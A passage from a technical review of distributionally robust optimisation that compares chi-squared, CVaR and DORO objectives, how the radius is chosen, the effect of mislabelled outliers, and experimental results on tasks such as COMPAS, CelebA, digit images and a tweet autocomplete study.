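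Two widely used formulas give much larger balls. Hashimoto and colleagues prove their bound on group loss by replacing (L − 1)² for every example with its largest value, (1/α − 1)², which it reaches only on the group itself. For a group of 10%, (L − 1)² is 81 on the group and 1 on everyone else, so its mean is 0.1 × 81 + 0.9 × 1 = 9, but their proof uses 81.

*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) uses the same value but applies the ½ consistently, so that 2ρ = (1/α − 1)². The training formula in Hashimoto and colleagues mixes conventions and doubles the radius again.

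| Smallest share α | 2ρ = 1/α − 1 | 2ρ = (1/α − 1)² | 2ρ = 2(1/α − 1)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | ρ = 0.5, multiplier 1.41 | ρ = 0.5, multiplier 1.41 | ρ = 1, multiplier 1.73 |
| 20% | ρ = 2, multiplier 2.24 | ρ = 8, multiplier 4.12 | ρ = 16, multiplier 5.74 |
| 10% | ρ = 4.5, multiplier 3.16 | ρ = 40.5, multiplier 9.06 | ρ = 81, multiplier 12.8 |
| 1% | ρ = 49.5, multiplier 10 | ρ = 4,900.5, multiplier 99 | ρ = 9,801, multiplier 140 |

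All three radii give a valid upper bound on the group's loss when α is at most one half. For larger α, (1/α − 1)² is smaller than 1/α − 1, so the radius in *DORO* is too small to guarantee the bound. This rarely matters, since the smaller of two separate groups never exceeds half the data.

The drawback of the larger radii is that they protect much smaller groups than the user asked for. A ball of radius ρ contains every group whose share is at least 1/(1 + 2ρ). If the user enters 10%, the ball covers every group down to 1.2% of the data with the formula in *DORO*, and down to 0.6% with the multiplier in Hashimoto and colleagues. For small α, the formula in *DORO* in effect replaces α with α².

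CVaR at level α gives a bound that is at least as tight as any of these. It allows every distribution with L ≤ 1/α, which includes every group of share α, and the chi-squared ball contains all of those distributions and more. Hence

worst-group risk ≤ CVaR at level α ≤ chi-squared robust risk

Zhai and colleagues prove this chain for their larger radius, and the derivation above extends it to 2ρ = 1/α − 1. The bound alone is therefore no reason to prefer the chi-squared ball. Hashimoto and colleagues chose it because it was straightforward to optimise and outperformed balls based on other divergences in their experiments.

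### One wrong label in a hundred examples

The difference between the radii matters most when the data contain errors. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.2 on each of 89 examples, 2.0 on each of ten minority examples, and 5.0 on one mislabeled example, and the user sets α = 0.1.

| Objective | Risk | Weight on the 89 easy examples | Weight on the minority | Weight on the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
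| ERM | 0.43 | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| CVaR at 10% | 2.30 | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Chi-squared, ρ = 4.5 | 2.55 | 3% | 77% | 20% |
| Chi-squared, ρ = 40.5 | 4.72 | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| Chi-squared, ρ = 81 | 5.00 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

If the wrong label were corrected and that example also had a loss of 0.2, all four robust objectives would give exactly 2.0, with all the weight on the minority. The larger radii do no harm on clean data of this kind, but one wrong label makes two of them almost useless for protecting the minority.

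They can even increase the minority's loss. Suppose a change to the parameters would reduce the loss on the wrong label from 5.0 to 4.5 but raise the loss on every minority example from 2.0 to 3.0. At ρ = 4.5, the change would raise the robust risk from 2.55 to 3.27, so training would not favor it. At ρ = 40.5, the change would lower the robust risk from 4.72 to 4.36, and at ρ = 81 from 5.0 to 4.5, so training would favor it. The robust risk is a valid bound on the minority's loss before and after the change, but in these last two cases the minority's loss rises by half while the bound falls.

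The smaller radius reduces this problem but does not remove it. If five of the 100 examples had wrong labels and a loss of 5.0, and 85 were easy, the wrong labels would have two thirds of the weight even at ρ = 4.5. The objective depends only on the losses, so it cannot distinguish a set of mislabelled examples from a small group that the model serves badly. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary could exploit this by creating a group of high-loss examples, and leave open whether a method can be both fair to unknown groups and robust to outliers. Zhai and colleagues identify outliers as a direct cause of DRO's poor results on real data.

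A larger dataset dilutes a single error but not a constant rate of errors. The largest share of the weight that a chi-squared ball can give to one example out of n is

(1 + √(2ρ(n − 1)))/n

as long as this is below 1. At ρ = 4.5, the limit is 31% for 100 examples and 3% for 10,000. If 5% of the labels are wrong, however, they can take two thirds of the weight in a dataset of any size.

The share reaches 100% when n is at most 1 + 2ρ. This matters for solvers that find η separately on each minibatch, because the batch size then replaces n. With α = 0.1 and the formula in *DORO*, all the weight falls on the single highest-loss example in any batch of 82 or fewer. The limit is 163 with the multiplier in Hashimoto and colleagues, but only ten with 2ρ = 1/α − 1. At a common batch size such as 64, training with either of the two larger balls therefore uses only the highest-loss example in each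 batch.

Full datasets can reach the same limit when the protected group is small. With 10,000 examples and α = 1%, the group has 100 members. Hashimoto and colleagues' multiplier then corresponds to 1 + 2ρ = 19,603, which exceeds the number of examples, so the robust risk equals the highest loss of any example.

### What a larger radius does to the solution

Sometimes the radius barely affects which model is best in the population. Duchi and Namkoong's example is linear regression where the linear model is correct for everyone and the noise is symmetric with a single peak. For any given error size, the true parameters make larger errors less likely than any other parameters do. They therefore minimise both the average loss and the robust risk at every radius. Robustness cannot improve on ERM here, and it may make estimates from a finite sample less precise.

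The radius matters when groups need different parameters. In another example, each group's data scatter around its own mean with the same amount of noise, and the model must fit a single value to all groups. ERM gives the average of the group means, weighted by group size. Duchi and Namkoong show that, for CVaR, the solution moves to the point whose greatest distance from any group mean is smallest as α approaches zero. With 90% of the data centred on 0 and 10% centred on 1, ERM gives 0.1 and the limit is 0.5. They report similar results for divergence balls such as chi-squared.

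In this limit, a group that makes up 1% of the population counts as much as one that makes up 50%, and the method reaches the limit without group labels. But this result applies to the full population. In a finite sample, a large enough ball puts all the weight on the single worst example, which may be an outlier rather than a member of any group that matters.

### How much data the robust risk needs

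A model trained on a sample of size n minimises the robust risk of that sample, which may differ from the robust risk in the population. Duchi and Namkoong bound the resulting shortfall for losses between 0 and M. They prove that, with a fixed chi-squared radius, it shrinks as 1/√n and that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case, both up to logarithmic factors. ERM has the same worst-case rate, so using a fixed chi-squared radius changes the constants but not the rate.

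The shortfall shrinks more slowly for some larger balls. In the Cressie–Read family, chi-squared has index k = 2, and a lower k gives a larger ball at the same ρ. For k between 1 and 2, the shortfall shrinks only as n to the power −(k − 1)/k.

| Index k | Shortfall shrinks as | Data needed to reduce it tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | n^(−1/2) | 100 times as much |
| 1.5 | n^(−1/3) | 1,000 times as much |
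| 1.25 | n^(−1/5) | 100,000 times as much |

The reason is that the robust risk depends heavily on rare events. Suppose the loss is M with probability 1/n and zero otherwise. About 37% of samples of size n contain no example with loss M, so their average loss and robust risk are both zero. The true average is only M/n, but the true chi-squared robust risk is about M√(2ρ/n). With n = 10,000 and ρ = 4.5, the average in such a sample is too low by 0.01% of M, and the robust risk is too low by 3% of M. The largest weight that a single example can have in a sample of this size is also 3%, so one missing example can cause a large error for the same reason that one wrong label can distort training. Lower values of k allow more extreme weights, which makes the error from a missing example larger.

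The radius affects the amount of data needed as well. For chi-squared and large n, the lower bound in Duchi and Namkoong on the error of any estimate of the robust risk simplifies to

M√(ρ/n)/16

With 2ρ = 1/α − 1 and a small α, this is proportional to 1/√(αn). Since the sample contains αn group members, the error shrinks at the same rate as that of an average over those members alone. With 2ρ = (1/α − 1)², the error is proportional to 1/(α√n) instead. For a group of 10%, ρ is then nine times as large, so keeping the lower bound at the same level takes nine times as much data.

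Their upper bound grows faster with the radius, in proportion to 1 + 2ρ, so these results establish how the error depends on n but not how it depends on ρ. The constants are also too large for planning a dataset. At ρ = 4.5 with a million examples, the bound that holds with 90% probability for a single fixed θ is about 1.2M, more than the full range of the loss. For a trained model, the bound also grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so it is uninformative for large networks.

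These are worst-case results, and typical problems may be easier. Duchi and Namkoong show that if the robust risk is smooth enough around its minimum, the trained parameters approach the best ones at the usual rate of 1/√n, even for the larger balls. They still consider how to choose the divergence and radius an open question, and recommend choosing both on validation data.

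## Simulations, small datasets and a study with users

Validation data help in choosing a radius only if they contain the kind of shift the radius is meant to guard against. ERM is hard to beat on a random sample from the training distribution, so ordinary validation tends to select a radius near zero. Duchi and Namkoong therefore start with simulations, where they control the shift and can test every model on it. They vary both ρ and the Cressie–Read index k, which is 2 for chi-squared and lower for larger balls.

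### Simulated shifts

One simulation used linear classifiers trained on 100 points with five features. Each point was labelled by its side of a boundary, and each label was then reversed with probability 10%. The radius was 0.5 throughout. The test set was 100,000 new points, labelled with the boundary rotated by angles from zero to a half-turn, which swaps the two sides. ERM had the lowest average loss without rotation. As the rotation increased, the ranking reversed, and the model trained with k = 1.5, which gave the largest ball at that radius, did best on large rotations.

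Only small rotations fall inside the chi-squared ball. A rotation of s degrees changes the label probabilities for a fraction s/180 of the points. For those points, the label that had a 10% chance now has a 90% chance, so L is 9 for that label and 1/9 for the other. The divergence is then about 3.56 · s/180, which reaches 0.5 at 25 degrees.

Beyond that angle, the gain probably comes simply from how the experiment's hinge loss penalizes confident mistakes. This loss is 1 when the model's score is zero and grows without limit as a wrong prediction becomes more confident. With unlimited data from this simulation, the chi-squared solution at ρ = 0.5 would set every weight to zero, so its loss would be 1 on every example at every rotation. ERM's average loss would be about 0.44 without rotation and 2.40 after a half-turn. The robust model would therefore have the lower loss on large rotations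 only because it made no prediction. With 100 training points the weights need not be exactly zero, but a lower loss here is weak evidence of better classification.

In a regression simulation, one feature's coefficient rose by 1 when the feature exceeded 1.645, which happens 5% of the time. Duchi and Namkoong trained on 2,000 examples with ρ from 0.001 to 4.5, and report that a larger ρ improved performance in the tail while slightly raising the average loss. They regard a coefficient halfway between its usual and rare values as the fully robust answer. The table compares this answer with ERM, using values calculated from their set-up assuming unlimited data.

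| | ERM | Halfway coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss on the rare 5% | 1.34 | 0.55 |
| Average loss on the other 95% | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Average loss overall | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 90th percentile of loss | 0.09 | 0.35 |

Their text describes the improvement as a fall in the 90th percentile, while the caption to their graph refers to losses on the minority and majority groups. The calculation also suggests that the caption is more likely to be right. Under ERM, almost all of the rare cases lie above the 90th percentile, so the percentile depends on the common cases, on which the model does worse as it becomes more robust.

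In a third simulation, about 90% of the 1,000 training examples followed one linear rule and the rest followed another. ERM and DRO were trained without group labels. As a benchmark, Duchi and Namkoong fitted a maximin estimator, which uses the labels to maximise the variance explained in the worse group. ERM had the lowest average loss and the highest minority loss, while the maximin estimator had a lower minority loss but a higher average loss. The robust models fell between the two, and their position depended on ρ and k.

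This is good evidence that the mechanism works when a high loss shows which group an example belongs to. The features and the noise had the same distribution in both groups, so the minority's loss could be higher only because the model fitted that group's rule badly. In real data, a high loss may have other causes.

### Choosing the radius without group labels

Duchi and Namkoong propose two ways to choose ρ and k. One uses only the training data:

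1. Sort the examples by outcome and divide them into five groups of equal size.
2. Hold out 20% of each group, and train one model for each combination of ρ and k on everything else.
3. Compute each model's loss on each of the five held-out sets, and choose the model whose worst result is lowest.

The alternative requires a small auxiliary sample from a population known to be worse off than average. The user trains on the main dataset and picks the ρ and k with the lowest loss on the auxiliary sample. That population may not be the one that most needs protection.

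In the two-group simulation, splitting by outcome reduced the minority's loss with very little increase in the average loss. Duchi and Namkoong then tested both methods on a continuum of groups. Each example had a hidden number G between 0 and 1 that set the mix of two linear rules, and values near 0 were less common. The aim was to do well at G = 0. Splitting by outcome gave a compromise between average and minority loss that they call somewhat conservative. Using an auxiliary sample of 100 examples led to a model that did well at G = 0 and lost little average performance, even though the sample came from G = 0.5.

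This was a fairly mild test. In their distribution, about 7% of examples have G below 0.1, compared with 22% above 0.9, so the training data contained plenty of examples close to the target group. Duchi and Namkoong tested the two methods only in simulations, and their results on real data come from trying a range of radii.

Splitting by outcome assumes that the hard examples have unusual outcomes. It also selects for noise, because the highest fifth of outcomes includes many examples with positive random error, for which even the true model's predictions would be too low. This hardly mattered in the simulation, where the noise had a standard deviation of only 0.1, but with noisier data we may learn little about any real group from the worst held-out set. With a yes-or-no label, the examples can't be sorted into five groups by outcome.

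*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) adapts the idea to classification by splitting on features instead. Within each known group, it arranges the examples along a line so that similar ones are close together, and divides the line into fifths. It holds out the top and bottom fifths in turn and picks the radius with the best minority-group accuracy. This creates a shift even when the label has only two values, but it requires group labels, and the paper uses a different kind of ball.

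Tests on real shifts support using an auxiliary sample. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues compared 22 methods on tabular data whose distribution changed between places or years. They found that DRO's performance varied widely with its settings, and concluded that a small validation sample from the target population "goes a long way". Choosing ρ this way requires identifying and sampling that population, so it needs some of the group information that the training method does not.

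### Typed digits, crime rates and dog breeds

Duchi and Namkoong's largest real-data experiment used 60,000 images of digits. They replaced up to 10% of the handwritten images with typed ones and tested on typed digits. They took features from a small neural network trained in the ordinary way and used DRO only for the linear classifier on top. Levy and colleagues later used a similar mixture of handwritten and typed digits to time their solvers. The table gives Duchi and Namkoong's error rates on typed digits, in per cent.

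| Typed share of training data | All digits, ERM | All digits, ρ = 50 | Digit 9, ERM | Digit 9, ρ = 50 | Digit 6, ERM | Digit 6, ρ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.35 | 16.78 | 30.12 | 25.98 | 35.63 | 38.39 |
| 0.1% | 12.14 | 10.40 | 21.95 | 17.03 | 21.06 | 14.27 |
| 0.17% | 11.05 | 9.48 | 19.00 | 10.83 | 19.69 | 12.80 |
| 1% | 6.01 | 5.18 | 10.73 | 5.81 | 7.97 | 7.97 |
| 1.67% | 5.07 | 3.82 | 9.35 | 4.13 | 6.59 | 5.91 |
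| 10% | 2.10 | 0.61 | 3.44 | 0.59 | 1.77 | 0.39 |

The error rate on handwritten digits stayed below 1% and rose by at most 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. DRO therefore reduced errors on the typed minority much more than it increased them on the handwritten majority, especially for the harder digits. On the digit 3, which Duchi and Namkoong class as easy, DRO made little difference when typed images were very rare.

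The results partly match the theory. When the training data had no typed images, no distribution in the ball contained any, and the error rate fell on the digit 9 but rose on the digit 6. A ball of radius 50 covers groups that make up at least about 1% of the data, so the bound on group loss does not apply to typed digits at 0.1% or 0.17%, although their error rate still fell by about a seventh. The largest relative improvement came when typed digits made up 10% of the data, where their error rate fell by 71%.

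In the crime experiment, Duchi and Namkoong compared DRO with lasso, ridge and elastic net, more familiar methods that limit the size of a model's coefficients. They predicted violent crime per head from 122 attributes of a community, using absolute error as the loss. They repeated the experiment on 50 random splits of 2,118 communities, with 1,800 for training and 318 for testing. DRO's median error was similar to that of the other methods or slightly higher, but its largest errors were much smaller. As ρ rose from 0.001 to 10, DRO's median error increased slowly and its maximum error fell.

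The last dataset contained photographs of 120 dog breeds, with 100 training images for each. Duchi and Namkoong trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for every breed and counted a test image as correctly classified if its breed had one of the five highest scores. On the hardest breed, accuracy was 17% with DRO and 3% with ERM, less than the 4% expected from guessing. Overall accuracy was also higher with DRO, at 38% against 28%. Performance on the breeds on which ERM did worst improved as ρ increased to 10 and then declined.

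The improvement in the average is unexpected if DRO trades average performance for tail performance. Duchi and Namkoong say it makes conclusions hard to draw, and suggest that small radii helped by regularising the model. Class imbalance may be another reason. Each yes-or-no classifier had 100 positive examples and 11,900 negative ones, so ERM could achieve a low average loss by giving every image a low score. DRO gives more weight to the rare positives. A fixed extra weight on them might have worked as well, but the experiment did not test this.

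### When noise causes the high losses

Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, built an example in which the highest losses come mostly from the majority, even though the model fits the minority worse. The minority makes up 15% of the data and follows a different line from the majority. Only the majority's outcomes are noisy. ERM fits the majority, so its average absolute error is 1 on the minority and 0.80 on the majority. Because of the noise, however, about three quarters of the 15% of examples with the highest losses belong to the majority. DRO on individual losses concentrates on these examples and does little to help the minority.

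Their remedy, marginal DRO, looks for groups of inputs with a high expected loss. In practice, it requires the weights to vary smoothly with the features, so that similar examples get similar weights and their noise averages out. One setting controls how smooth the weights must be, and its two extremes give ERM and DRO on individual losses.

Duchi and colleagues compared the methods on COMPAS, the rearrest dataset, using linear models and 100 random splits. For each of seven attributes, such as sex or age, they divided people into two groups and measured the error rate in the group where the model did worse. ERM's error rates were between 37.5% and 44.6%. Chi-squared DRO's were 4 to 11 percentage points higher than ERM's, and CVaR's were 1 to 7 points higher. Marginal DRO, at the better of two smoothness settings, had error rates 1 to 3 points lower than ERM's on six attributes and 0.4 points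 higher on the seventh.

The chi-squared ball was larger than necessary. The minority share was set to α = 0.4, but the dual used 1/α as its multiplier, where 1/√α would have been enough. The resulting ball has a radius of about 2.6 instead of 0.75 and covers groups down to 16% of the data. A smaller radius might have done less harm. But CVaR had the correct multiplier and also did worse than ERM, so the radius alone does not explain the result.

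DRO can help even when the data are noisy. In another test, Duchi and colleagues trained models to predict how similar people consider two words, using 1,989 individual ratings. Thirteen people had rated each pair, so the researchers could test against the average rating, which is nearly noise-free. ERM was little better than random on the hardest 5% or so of the test set. DRO on individual losses cut that error by nearly half, and marginal DRO reduced it further. When they trained on red wines and tested on white ones, marginal DRO improved on ERM at every group size, but DRO on individual losses performed poorly under the shift.

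*Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2022) compared 17 methods on eight small tabular datasets, including COMPAS and the crime data, using more than 340,000 configurations. Tree ensembles trained on the average loss matched or beat the robust methods on worst-group accuracy on every dataset, apart from two differences that were not statistically significant. On the largest dataset, 12,000 configurations of the tree method XGBoost took one day on a single processor, while 3,250 chi-squared runs took 58 GPU-days. The DRO models were neural networks, which often do worse than trees on tabular data, so the comparison is better evidence about the choice of model than about the objective.

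Gardner and colleagues also found that, among the chi-squared models, the one with the lowest CVaR had significantly lower worst-group accuracy than the one with the highest overall accuracy. Hedged predictions can produce a low tail loss, as in the rotation example, so tail loss is a poor basis for choosing ρ when the goal is accuracy.

*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a later paper that Namkoong co-wrote, extended the study of real shifts to eight datasets and 45 methods, and found that robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and the tuning of its other settings mattered more than the ball or its radius. Most of the shifts changed how the outcome depended on the features, perhaps often because an important feature was missing. A chi-squared ball can contain such changes, but it also contains many others, and nothing directs training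 towards the one that will occur.

### A service that loses the users it serves badly

Hashimoto and colleagues' experiments concern a shift that the model itself causes. Their simplest example has two groups of users, at −1 and 1. The service chooses a number θ, and each user's loss is the squared distance from θ. A fraction e^(−loss) of the users stay for the next round, and equal numbers of new users join each group.

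With equal groups, ERM gives θ = 0 and everyone has a loss of 1. If one group's share rises to 51%, ERM moves to θ = 0.02, which lowers that group's loss to 0.96 and raises the other's to 1.04. The larger group then keeps a higher fraction of its members, and the imbalance grows by about 10% a round. A robust model with ρ = 0.5 keeps θ at exactly 0 as long as the smaller group has at least 15% of the users. Both groups then lose the same fraction of their members, and equal numbers of newcomers join each group, which reduces the imbalance by about 63% a round.

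Hashimoto and colleagues simulated a similar process with a classifier. Two clusters of users start at the same size, and one boundary classifies both well, but the best boundary for either cluster is right only half the time on the other. About 1,000 new users join each cluster every round, and existing users leave at a rate equal to their cluster's error rate. Under these rules, a cluster with a 1% error rate would level off at 100,000 users and one with a 50% error rate at 2,000.

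In most runs, ERM's accuracy on the minority dropped rapidly after about 300 rounds. DRO, with η = 0.95 for α_min = 0.2, kept minority accuracy at about 80%. In a separate test of group size, DRO's accuracy on the minority was still 75% when it made up only 1% of the data.

The radius may explain why DRO protected groups far smaller than the nominal 20%. If Hashimoto and colleagues found η with their published multiplier, the ball covered groups down to about 3%. The simulation also suits the method, because the labels contain no random errors and each cluster is classified less accurately when the boundary fits the other. DRO can stop the feedback loop under these conditions, but the simulation doesn't show how often real services meet them.

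### The autocomplete study

For their study with users, Hashimoto and colleagues built an autocomplete system for tweets. They used a corpus of 366,361 tweets, for which an earlier study had estimated each author's demographic group. The tweets are in two dialects, which they call African-American English and Standard-American English. They trained simple models that predict the next word from the current one, using both ERM and DRO on each of five mixtures of the dialects, which produced ten systems.

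Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, each retyped ten tweets in one of the dialects with the help of one system. They then answered a survey, which measured retention by whether they would use the suggestions for their own writing and satisfaction by a rating from 1 to 5. There were 50 responses for each combination of system and dialect, or 1,000 in all.

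Running a live service over time would have been too expensive, so Hashimoto and colleagues used the answers to estimate satisfaction and retention for every possible mixture of dialects, and then simulated how the two user groups would grow or shrink. In the simulation, DRO raised median satisfaction for the African-American English group from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 0.7 to 0.85. Both measures fell slightly for the other group.

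The gains are plausible but imprecisely estimated. With 50 answers on each side, the difference between retention rates of 0.70 and 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.08, so it is less than two standard errors. The simulation pools answers across mixtures, which may reduce the error. But the error bars in the published graphs show only the middle half of the results from resampling the survey.

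The satisfaction score also reflected how happy workers were with the whole paid task, including an on-screen keyboard they had to operate with a mouse. The retention question recorded only whether workers intended to come back, and nobody observed whether they did. Workers were assigned a dialect at random, regardless of how they normally write, so their answers may differ from those of people who write in it every day.

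Unexpectedly, the minority group was more satisfied than the majority under DRO, and more likely to stay. The workers' comments suggested that they valued help with slang more than help with common words. Hashimoto and colleagues take this as a sign of a slight mismatch between the training loss and what users want. DRO can equalise only the loss it is trained on, and in this study the groups differed in satisfaction even when their prediction losses were equal.

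## Tests on neural networks: outliers, accuracy and model selection

The autocomplete study used very simple models. In *DORO*, Zhai and colleagues trained much larger networks on the chi-squared objective and found that it helped the worst-served group far less reliably.

They compared it with ERM on the COMPAS rearrest data, CelebA and CivilComments. The task in CelebA is to recognise celebrities' hair colour from photographs, and the task in CivilComments is to classify online comments as toxic or not. Attributes such as sex, race or the identity mentioned in a comment define the groups. Neither method used group labels in training.

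| | Average accuracy, ERM | Average accuracy, DRO | Worst-group accuracy, ERM | Worst-group accuracy, DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 69.3% | 67.9% | 68.8% | 67.3% |
| CelebA | 95.0% | 83.9% | 53.9% | 67.8% |
| CivilComments | 92.0% | 90.1% | 64.6% | 65.6% |

DRO lowered worst-group accuracy on COMPAS and raised it by one point on CivilComments, a gain too small to mean much. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy by 14 points but lowered average accuracy by 11. Few men in CelebA are blond, so a network can do well on average by treating sex as a clue to hair colour. High losses then indicate a real minority, as they do in the simulations where DRO works.

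DRO's accuracy also swung widely from one epoch to the next, so the quality of the final model depended heavily on when training stopped.

### Removing outliers and adding them back

Zhai and colleagues suspected that outliers caused both problems, and tested this on COMPAS. After they removed 1,000 training points with high losses and retrained, DRO was more accurate and much more stable. When they then flipped 20% of the labels, the instability returned.

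Removing points is the weaker of these tests. COMPAS has only about 7,200 records, so removing 1,000 takes out a large part of it. The points with the highest losses also include people who are hard to predict, not just people with wrong labels, so any method would look steadier without them. Flipping labels changes only the noise, so it is better evidence that wrong labels are enough to destabilise DRO. It is also a severe test, because a distribution in a ball of radius 2 or more can put all its weight on a fifth of the data.

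DORO, which stands for distributional and outlier robust optimisation, assumes that a share ε of the training data is contamination. It looks for the model with the lowest robust risk on what is left after the most favourable removal of that share. The most favourable removal takes out the highest losses, so each training step is simple:

1. Draw a minibatch of n examples and compute their losses.
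2. Discard the εn examples with the highest losses.
3. Solve for η on the remaining examples.
4. Take a gradient step with the resulting weights.

In the earlier example of 100 data points, with ten from a minority and one wrong label, chi-squared DRO at ρ = 4.5 gives the mislabeled example 20% of the weight. With ε = 1%, DORO discards that example and puts all the weight on the minority. If every label is correct, the same setting discards one of the ten minority examples and lowers the robust risk only from 2.0 to 1.92. But ε = 10% would discard all ten, and training would ignore the minority it should protect.

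So ε must be at least as large as the rate of wrong labels and well below the share of the minority. If the minority makes up 0.8% of the data and 1% of the labels are wrong, any ε large enough to remove all the wrong labels is also large enough to remove the whole minority.

Minibatches make the removal less precise. With ε = 1%, DORO discards one example from a batch of 128. If 1% of the labels are wrong, about 28% of batches contain no wrong label and lose a correct example, while 37% contain two or more wrong labels and keep at least one of them. DORO's objective also loses convexity, because the minimum of several convex functions is generally not convex.

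With DORO, worst-group accuracy for the chi-squared ball was 69.2% on COMPAS, 68.3% on CelebA and 67.2% on CivilComments. These figures are 1.9, 0.6 and 1.6 points higher than with ordinary chi-squared DRO, but the last two gains are about the size of the variation between repeated runs. DORO helped CVaR more on CelebA, raising worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 72.2% and average accuracy from 82.8% to 92.9%. Outliers therefore explain part of DRO's poor performance, but removing them did not make the chi-squared ball the best choice.

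*Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho, 2025) adds a similar filter to a Bayesian form of DRO. The filter discards observations that fit poorly during training.

### The best α was not the minority's share

The theory suggests setting α to the share of the smallest group. In the *DORO* experiments, that share was about 0.008, yet the best α was about 0.25 to 0.3.

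Part of the difference comes from the formula that turns α into a radius, which gives a larger ball than necessary. The formula gives ρ = 4.5 for α = 0.25 and ρ = 2.7 for α = 0.3, and these balls cover groups as small as 10% and 16% of the data, respectively. Even so, the best ball was far too small to cover a group of 0.8%, so the upper bound on group loss did not apply to that group.

Minibatches probably explain this. At α = 0.008, the paper's formula puts all the weight on a single example in any batch of up to 15,377 examples, and the tight formula, 2ρ = 1/α − 1, does so in any batch of up to 125. A network that learns from one example per batch, usually an outlier, is unlikely to learn much about a minority. The α that gives a valid guarantee can therefore be useless for training, and tuning α on validation data trades protection against noise.

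### Error rates ignore who is affected

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, raise an objection that applies even to data without outliers. Most people judge a classifier by its error rate, the average of the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Hu and colleagues prove that ranking classifiers by their robust error rate gives the same order as ranking them by their ordinary error rate.

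The chi-squared case follows from the closed form for the robust risk. If a classifier makes errors on a fraction p of the data, the 0–1 loss has mean p and variance p(1 − p), so

robust error = p + √(2ρ · p(1 − p))

This holds until p reaches 1/(1 + 2ρ). Beyond that point the ball contains a distribution made up entirely of errors, and the robust error is 100%. At ρ = 0.5, an ordinary error rate of 5% becomes a robust error of 27%, 10% becomes 40% and 20% becomes 60%.

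The right-hand side depends on the classifier only through p, so it is the same whether the errors all fall on one group or are spread evenly. Of two classifiers, the one with fewer errors has the lower robust error, unless both robust errors have reached 100%. Hu and colleagues' proof covers every divergence of the form E_P[f(L)].

Networks train on a surrogate for the 0–1 loss, such as cross-entropy, because the 0–1 loss has zero gradient almost everywhere. For such a surrogate, the robust and ordinary solutions do differ, but Hu and colleagues show that DRO can still have a solution that predicts the same labels as the best classifier for the training distribution. Their proof assumes unlimited data, a model that can represent any function, and a classification-calibrated loss, meaning one, like cross-entropy, whose minimiser makes as few errors as possible.

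Suppose everyone in a dataset has the same features, and 90% of them have label A. ERM with cross-entropy gives A a probability of 90%. DRO at ρ = 0.5 gives it 60%, the least certain prediction that matches some distribution in the ball. Both models predict A for everyone, so DRO is no more accurate on the 10% with the other label. At ρ = 0.89 and above, DRO gives both labels 50%.

Hu and colleagues prove a weaker result for limited data and an ordinary model. If the model outputs a single score, every stationary point of DRO is also a stationary point of ERM with a "steeper" loss, which penalises large errors more heavily. For the chi-squared ball, the ReLU-squared loss at the optimal η is such a loss. The steeper loss is still classification-calibrated if a score of zero gets a positive gradient. With logistic loss, this requires η to be below log 2, or about 0.69. Above that same value,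 a constant classifier becomes a perfect solution. So in the range of η where training works, the target of DRO is the classifier with the fewest errors on the training distribution, but the loss it uses is more sensitive to outliers.

DRO may still help despite these results. A real model cannot represent every function, so fitting one group well may mean fitting another less well, and a steeper loss can shift this trade-off towards the minority. This presumably happened on CelebA. The theorem on error rates also concerns the worst distribution in the whole ball, whereas worst-group accuracy concerns a few particular distributions inside it, so two classifiers with the same robust error can have very different worst-group accuracy. The theorem rules out the robust error rate as a measure of fairness, but it does not prove that training on a robust surrogate loss is pointless.

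### Giving a whole group the same weight

Hu and colleagues trace the problem to the freedom of the ball, which can reweight every example separately. They propose that the user divide the data into categories and give all the examples in a category the same weight. The robust error then depends on which categories the errors fall in. For moderate radii it equals

average error + √(2ρ · variance of the error rates between categories)

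where each category counts in proportion to its size.

The experiment used linear models on data whose classes had been merged, so each class contained several hidden sub-categories. The DRO methods were not given the future mix of sub-categories or the test labels, but the category-based version received the sub-category of each training example. The table gives error rates in per cent on the original mix and on the worst mix within the radius.

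| Dataset | Original mix: ERM | Original mix: DRO | Original mix: category weights | Worst mix: ERM | Worst mix: DRO | Worst mix: category weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | 19.0 | 20.6 | 23.3 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 31.1 |
| Satellite images | 36.4 | 44.2 | 40.7 | 62.1 | 66.2 | 50.5 |
| Letters | 17.5 | 28.0 | 34.2 | 52.1 | 60.1 | 43.0 |
| Digits | 13.3 | 13.7 | 17.3 | 22.6 | 23.2 | 19.9 |

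DRO over individual examples did worse than ERM on both measures on every dataset. Category weights reduced the error on the worst mix by 3 to 12 points but raised it on the original mix. These figures are for a KL ball of radius 0.5, and Hu and colleagues report a similar pattern for chi-squared. They fixed the radius in advance and tuned only the regularisation, so a smaller radius might have made DRO less harmful. The test also favours category weights, because it measures exactly what training with them optimises.

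Jung, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Re-weighting based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization*, apply the same idea to fairness. For each class, they reweight the groups within a separate chi-squared ball around equal weights, regardless of group size. They also allow negative weights, so the worst case is exactly the average group loss plus a multiple of the standard deviation of the group losses. Negative weights can favor raising the loss of the best-served group, which helps Jung and colleagues equalize accuracy across groups but would be a defect if the aim were to help the worst group. They tune the radius and report a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than earlier methods on tabular, image and text data. Both approaches need group labels in training.

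### When a network fits every training example

Large networks often have enough parameters to fit their training data perfectly. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks*, which studies group DRO, points out that if the average training loss is close to zero, the training loss of every group is too, so a robust objective has nothing left to improve. Any remaining difference between groups comes from how well the network generalises to new examples.

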